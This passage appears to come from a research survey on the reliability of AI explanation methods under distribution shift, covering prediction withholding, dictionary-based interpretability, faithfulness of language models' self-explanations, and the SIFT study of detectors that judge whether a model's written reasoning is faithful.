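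If a system withholds only the explanation, users still see the prediction. The quality testers in the 2020 study judged models by their labels, so hiding the shirt's heat map would probably have little effect on the 99%. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) trains a system to withhold the prediction too when it cannot offer a satisfactory explanation. A developer, however, may want to see the cases that should be hidden from users. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes an oddly written five that a network read as a zero. The detector flagged it and retrieved similar training examples. The input resembled the fives and looked quite different from the zeros, so a person could identify the correct digit.

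### When the checking tool meets new data

Any explanation tool that learns from data can receive inputs unlike its training data. Dictionary-based explainers, for example, describe a language model's internal values as combinations of a learned set of directions. According to *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), these descriptions become less faithful when the text shifts to another period or subject. The tests used GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, which are both small and old by current standards.

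Results for explanations that language models write themselves are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations help others predict what a model will do. For the best models, they corrected about a third of wrong predictions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training a model to explain itself faithfully can also make its explanations more faithful on classification tasks it was not trained on. Neither result establishes how faithful the explanations are on truly unfamiliar input, which is hard even to define for a model trained on much of the internet.

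*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, using 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight model families, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every existing detector's score fell by at least 0.15 when it was applied to new subjects, models or languages. One detector fell from 0.77 to 0.48 in another language.

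The researchers had predicted that the shift alone would make verdicts inconsistent at a rate above 0.25. The rate was only 0.050 for one existing detector and 0.074 for their own, SIFT, and over 80% of the inconsistency came from random seeds. SIFT is trained to give the same verdict when only the wording or language changes. It scored 0.72 on their overall measure of reliability, and a simple combination of four detectors scored 0.71. To keep its error rate within a guaranteed limit, SIFT had to withhold its verdict on 51% of the cases.
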